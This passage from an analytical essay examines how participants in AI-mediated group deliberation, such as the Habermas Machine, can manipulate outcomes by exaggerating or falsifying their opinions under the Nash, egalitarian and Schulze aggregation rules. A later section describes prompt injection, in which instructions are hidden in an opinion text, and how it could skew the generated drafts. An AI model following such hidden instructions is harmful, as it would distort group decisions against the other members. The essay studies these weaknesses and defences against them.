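The driver has a harder time under the Nash rule. He prefers C to B, so he writes that any lower limit would ruin him, and the model lowers his scores for A and B. If scores can't go below 1, B's product falls from 3888 to 1296 while A's stays at 2401, so A wins, and he likes A least. But the reward model in the 2022 system has no such minimum. If his predicted scores fall to 0.4 for A and 0.7 for B, the products become 960 and 907, and C wins with 1024. One person can therefore veto any statement under the Nash rule if their predicted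 score for it is close enough to zero.

The egalitarian rule gives one person even more influence. If someone's predicted scores are lower than everyone else's for every draft, the rule picks that person's favourite. Anyone can get such scores by writing a sufficiently negative opinion, without knowing the drafts or the other members' views. If two people try this, the one who sounds more negative gets their favourite. A fixed scale limits how far they can go because no score can fall below 1, but when the lowest scores tie at 1, the tie-break determines the result.

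*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves a similar result for training a model on people's feedback. It gives one example for a utilitarian method and one for MaxMin-RLHF, the maximin method of Chakraborty and colleagues. In the maximin example, two people each get a payoff of 1/2 if both report honestly, but one of them can get 3/4 by misreporting.

### Why rankings don't solve the problem

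Switching to rankings limits how much anyone can gain by exaggerating. With A, B and C, the driver's predicted ballot cannot affect the Schulze winner, because the other four all rank A first. But no reasonable voting rule completely removes the incentive to lie. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about rules that always pick a single winner from the rankings without using chance. If at least three options can win and voters may hold any ranking, then either one voter dictates the result, or in some situation a voter can get a better result by submitting a false ranking.

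A voter can also gain by misreporting preferences under the Schulze method. In the earlier example of four traffic measures, the lower limit won. Neighbour 4 preferred cameras, then a crossing, then the lower limit, then speed humps. If he pretends to prefer the crossing to the cameras, the cameras' victory over the crossing shrinks from 4–1 to 3–2. This weakens the lower limit's strongest chain to the crossing, so the lower limit and the crossing tie for first place. He prefers the crossing to the lower limit, so any chance of the crossing winning is an improvement for him.

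In the Habermas Machine's simulated election, people supply a paragraph and the model fills in their ballots. Gibbard's version of the theorem covers this because it applies to any procedure in which people's actions, of whatever kind, determine the outcome. If three or more outcomes are possible and no one person dictates the outcome, someone with some set of preferences has no action that is best regardless of what the others do. Writing an honest opinion therefore can't always be the best strategy for everyone. The theorem doesn't establish how often lying helps or how hard it is to find a lie that works. It also doesn't cover the random sampling of drafts, but that sampling mainly makes the effect of a lie harder to predict.

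*Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) studies these incentives with a theoretical model of how people choose what to reveal to an AI proxy that will represent them.

### Tests of manipulation, and what participants can see

The most direct recent test is of prompt injection, a cruder method in which someone hides instructions to the language model in an ordinary-looking text, such as an opinion. Gudiño-Rosero simulated these attacks using data from a 2023 deliberation experiment in the UK. The attacks' success varied with the balance of opinions in the group and the rhetorical strategy. Models that reasoned before answering were more robust. He also studied a defence that detects injections and converts opinions into a structured form before the model uses them.

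The DeepMind systems are partly protected because their reward model reads one opinion at a time, so instructions hidden in the driver's paragraph can distort only his own predicted scores. Under a ranked rule, this gives him at most control of one ballot, which he was entitled to anyway. Under the egalitarian rule, controlling his own scores may be enough to decide which statement wins. The generator is more exposed because it reads everyone's opinions together. An attack could make all sixteen drafts favour one side, and the other members' predicted scores would then be of little use, since every draft would be bad for them.

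Subtler strategies are probably hard to plan, because participants see neither the drafts nor the scores before they write. The driver doesn't know that A, B and C will exist, so he can't calculate which false opinion would help. Under the Nash rule, a wrong guess could get him A. The generator also uses his paragraph to write the drafts, so an exaggerated opinion may produce drafts that suit the person he is pretending to be.

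This reply is good when five strangers use the system once. It is weaker under the egalitarian rule, where a participant can gain influence by sounding miserable without seeing any drafts. It is also weaker in the second round of the Habermas Machine, where people have read several statements before they write critiques, and for a council or residents' association that uses the system every month. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* grants that the Habermas Machine assumes sincere opinions, and that people might learn to manipulate it through repeated use without understanding how it works. The essay calls for red teaming, in which testers try to break the system, and for ways to detect insincere opinions or encourage honest ones.

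To correct prediction errors, the essay suggests showing participants what the model predicts for them and letting them change it. This would help people whose predicted scores are wrong, but it would also make manipulation easier, because people could see how each change to their opinion moves their scores. An operator could reduce that risk by finalizing the drafts first and letting people correct their scores only once, without seeing anyone else's.
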